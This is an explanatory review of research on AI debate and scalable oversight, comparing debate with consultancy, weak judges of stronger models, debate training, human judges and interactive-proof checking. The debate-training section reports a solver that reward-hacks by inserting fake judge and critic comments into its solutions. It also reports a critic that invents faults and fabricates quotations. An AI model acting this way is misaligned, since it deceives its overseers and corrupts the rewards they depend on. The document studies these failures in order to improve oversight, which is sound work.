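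*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with language models as debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. The table gives the share of questions judges answered correctly.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
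|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made model judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

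The judge couldn't see the story, so the debaters' quotations gave it evidence it couldn't otherwise get. An overseer often has the opposite problem because it can see all the code or the whole proof but can't easily judge it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, it did not consistently do better with debate than when it answered the question alone.

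Random assignment also makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. A model that chooses its own answer would usually be right more often.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with hearing from one or two consultants. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers but did not reply to each other, and 56.7% with one consultant. On easy questions, they did almost as well with two consultants (82.2%) as with debate (82.5%). Most of debate's advantage over one consultant therefore seems to come from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the replies.

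### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate where the judge could see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the solver also defended its solution. In debate, a critic was added that could agree or disagree with the solver, so neither model had to argue for something it had judged false.

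They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
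|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the difference could be due to chance. The gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, so the exact sizes of these effects are not very reliable.

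In the successful pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. So the judges had not just become more suspicious but had got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling whether a solution is correct, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking solutions for itself once a critic had given an opinion. Five pairings are too few to show whether either condition would be enough alone.

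Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge did as well with only the solution and the critic's opening statement as it did with the full debate, and in the successful pairings it gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single decision.

The successful judges also scored within three points of their critics. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would do as well, although the high rates of checking suggest that these judges did more than copy. The result therefore depends heavily on the critic being right. It also provides little evidence about the motive central to the original theory, because nobody had trained these critics to win.

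### Training a solver and a critic against each other

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did give the critic that motive in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a smaller model that did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

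For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its solutions included claims that the problems were flawed, and fake comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained those fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Wen and colleagues had seen training on human approval fail in a similar way.

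With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed almost half of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

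The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, as the theory predicts. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often accepted solutions as correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. The reward encouraged inventing faults as strongly as it encouraged asking for missing reasons.

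Without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think models trained to debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed and made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. A rebuttal did not improve the normal judge's accuracy, as Elasky and colleagues also found. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful when the judge can't check a critique for itself.

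A clearer explanation did not replace the critic. When the researchers told a lone solver to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than that of a lone solver without this instruction, and then fell quickly.

The judge was told to consider only the final answer, so a critic that exposes an unjustified step should still lose if the answer is right. The training therefore rewards correct answers more directly than sound reasons. Mathematics is also a favourable test because each problem has a definite answer. On questions of value or judgement, a persuasive critic may be harder to tell from a correct one.

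### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, defending both true and false statements that the researchers assigned.

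| What people answered after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultancy on the same question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The rise in accuracy after a debate on the same question is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but part of it may come from the low starting point. If the debate had simply made everyone guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The people in the consultancy experiment started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. The final percentages match 53 correct answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy, and with those numbers the nine-point difference could be chance. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't firmly establish that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy.

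The experiment in which people answered a related question after reading a debate comes closest to testing whether debate teaches them anything. For example, they might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. They would then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners really flew could work out the answer.

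Accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, which is compatible with guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people did about as well on them as on the ones debated. But that comparison is also very uncertain, with an interval from 13 points worse to 15 points better. Even a clear gain would have shown only that people had picked up a fact about the topic. Testing whether they had learned to judge such claims would require a new topic and no debate.

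More confident judges were more often right. Across the experiments in which people judged the question being debated, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

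Results for model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these judges already knew far more about the topics than the people did, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the strong results with hidden stories. The questions tested knowledge of facts more than long reasoning, and no outside expert checked the statements the researchers wrote.

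### Checking a claim without an opponent

Most people who use a language model have no opposing model to point out its mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person in that situation can safely accept the model's claim. In an interactive proof, a weak checker tests a powerful prover by asking questions whose answers the checker can verify. Here, the person requests details and checks them, accepting the claim after enough checks have passed and rejecting it if any fails. The model's explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because only the checks count as evidence.

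They prove limits on both kinds of mistake. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the model answers question $t$ adequately and $h_t$ the probability that the person then checks it correctly. If the person makes enough checks for a chosen error level $\delta$, and $n$ is the number of checks, then

$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge \prod_{t=1}^{n} a_t h_t$$

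The limit on false claims holds whatever the model does, as long as each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. One of their examples is a quick random test for whether someone has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly. A wrong result passes this test at most half the time. Suppose the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks and the model always answers adequately. A wrong result then passes each check at most 52% of the time, so after five checks:

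$$0.52^5 \approx 0.04 \qquad\qquad 0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

The person accepts at most 4% of wrong results and at least 90% of right ones. With ten checks, they would accept at most about 0.1% of wrong results, but the guaranteed minimum for right ones would fall to 82%, because each extra check is another chance to make a mistake. That minimum would be lower still if reviewers make more mistakes as they tire, which they may.

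Other claims are much harder to check this way. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes. If the schedule has to meet 500 requirements and breaks one, a random check has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the clash. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 1,500 random checks, three times as many as going through the whole list. As in other cases of the hidden-flaw problem, an opponent who had spotted the clash could name the two talks, and the organiser would need only one check.

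Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which another model played the person's part. Answers that this model accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the 2% error rate in the example is an assumption. Anyone using the method would first have to measure how often real reviewers make mistakes.
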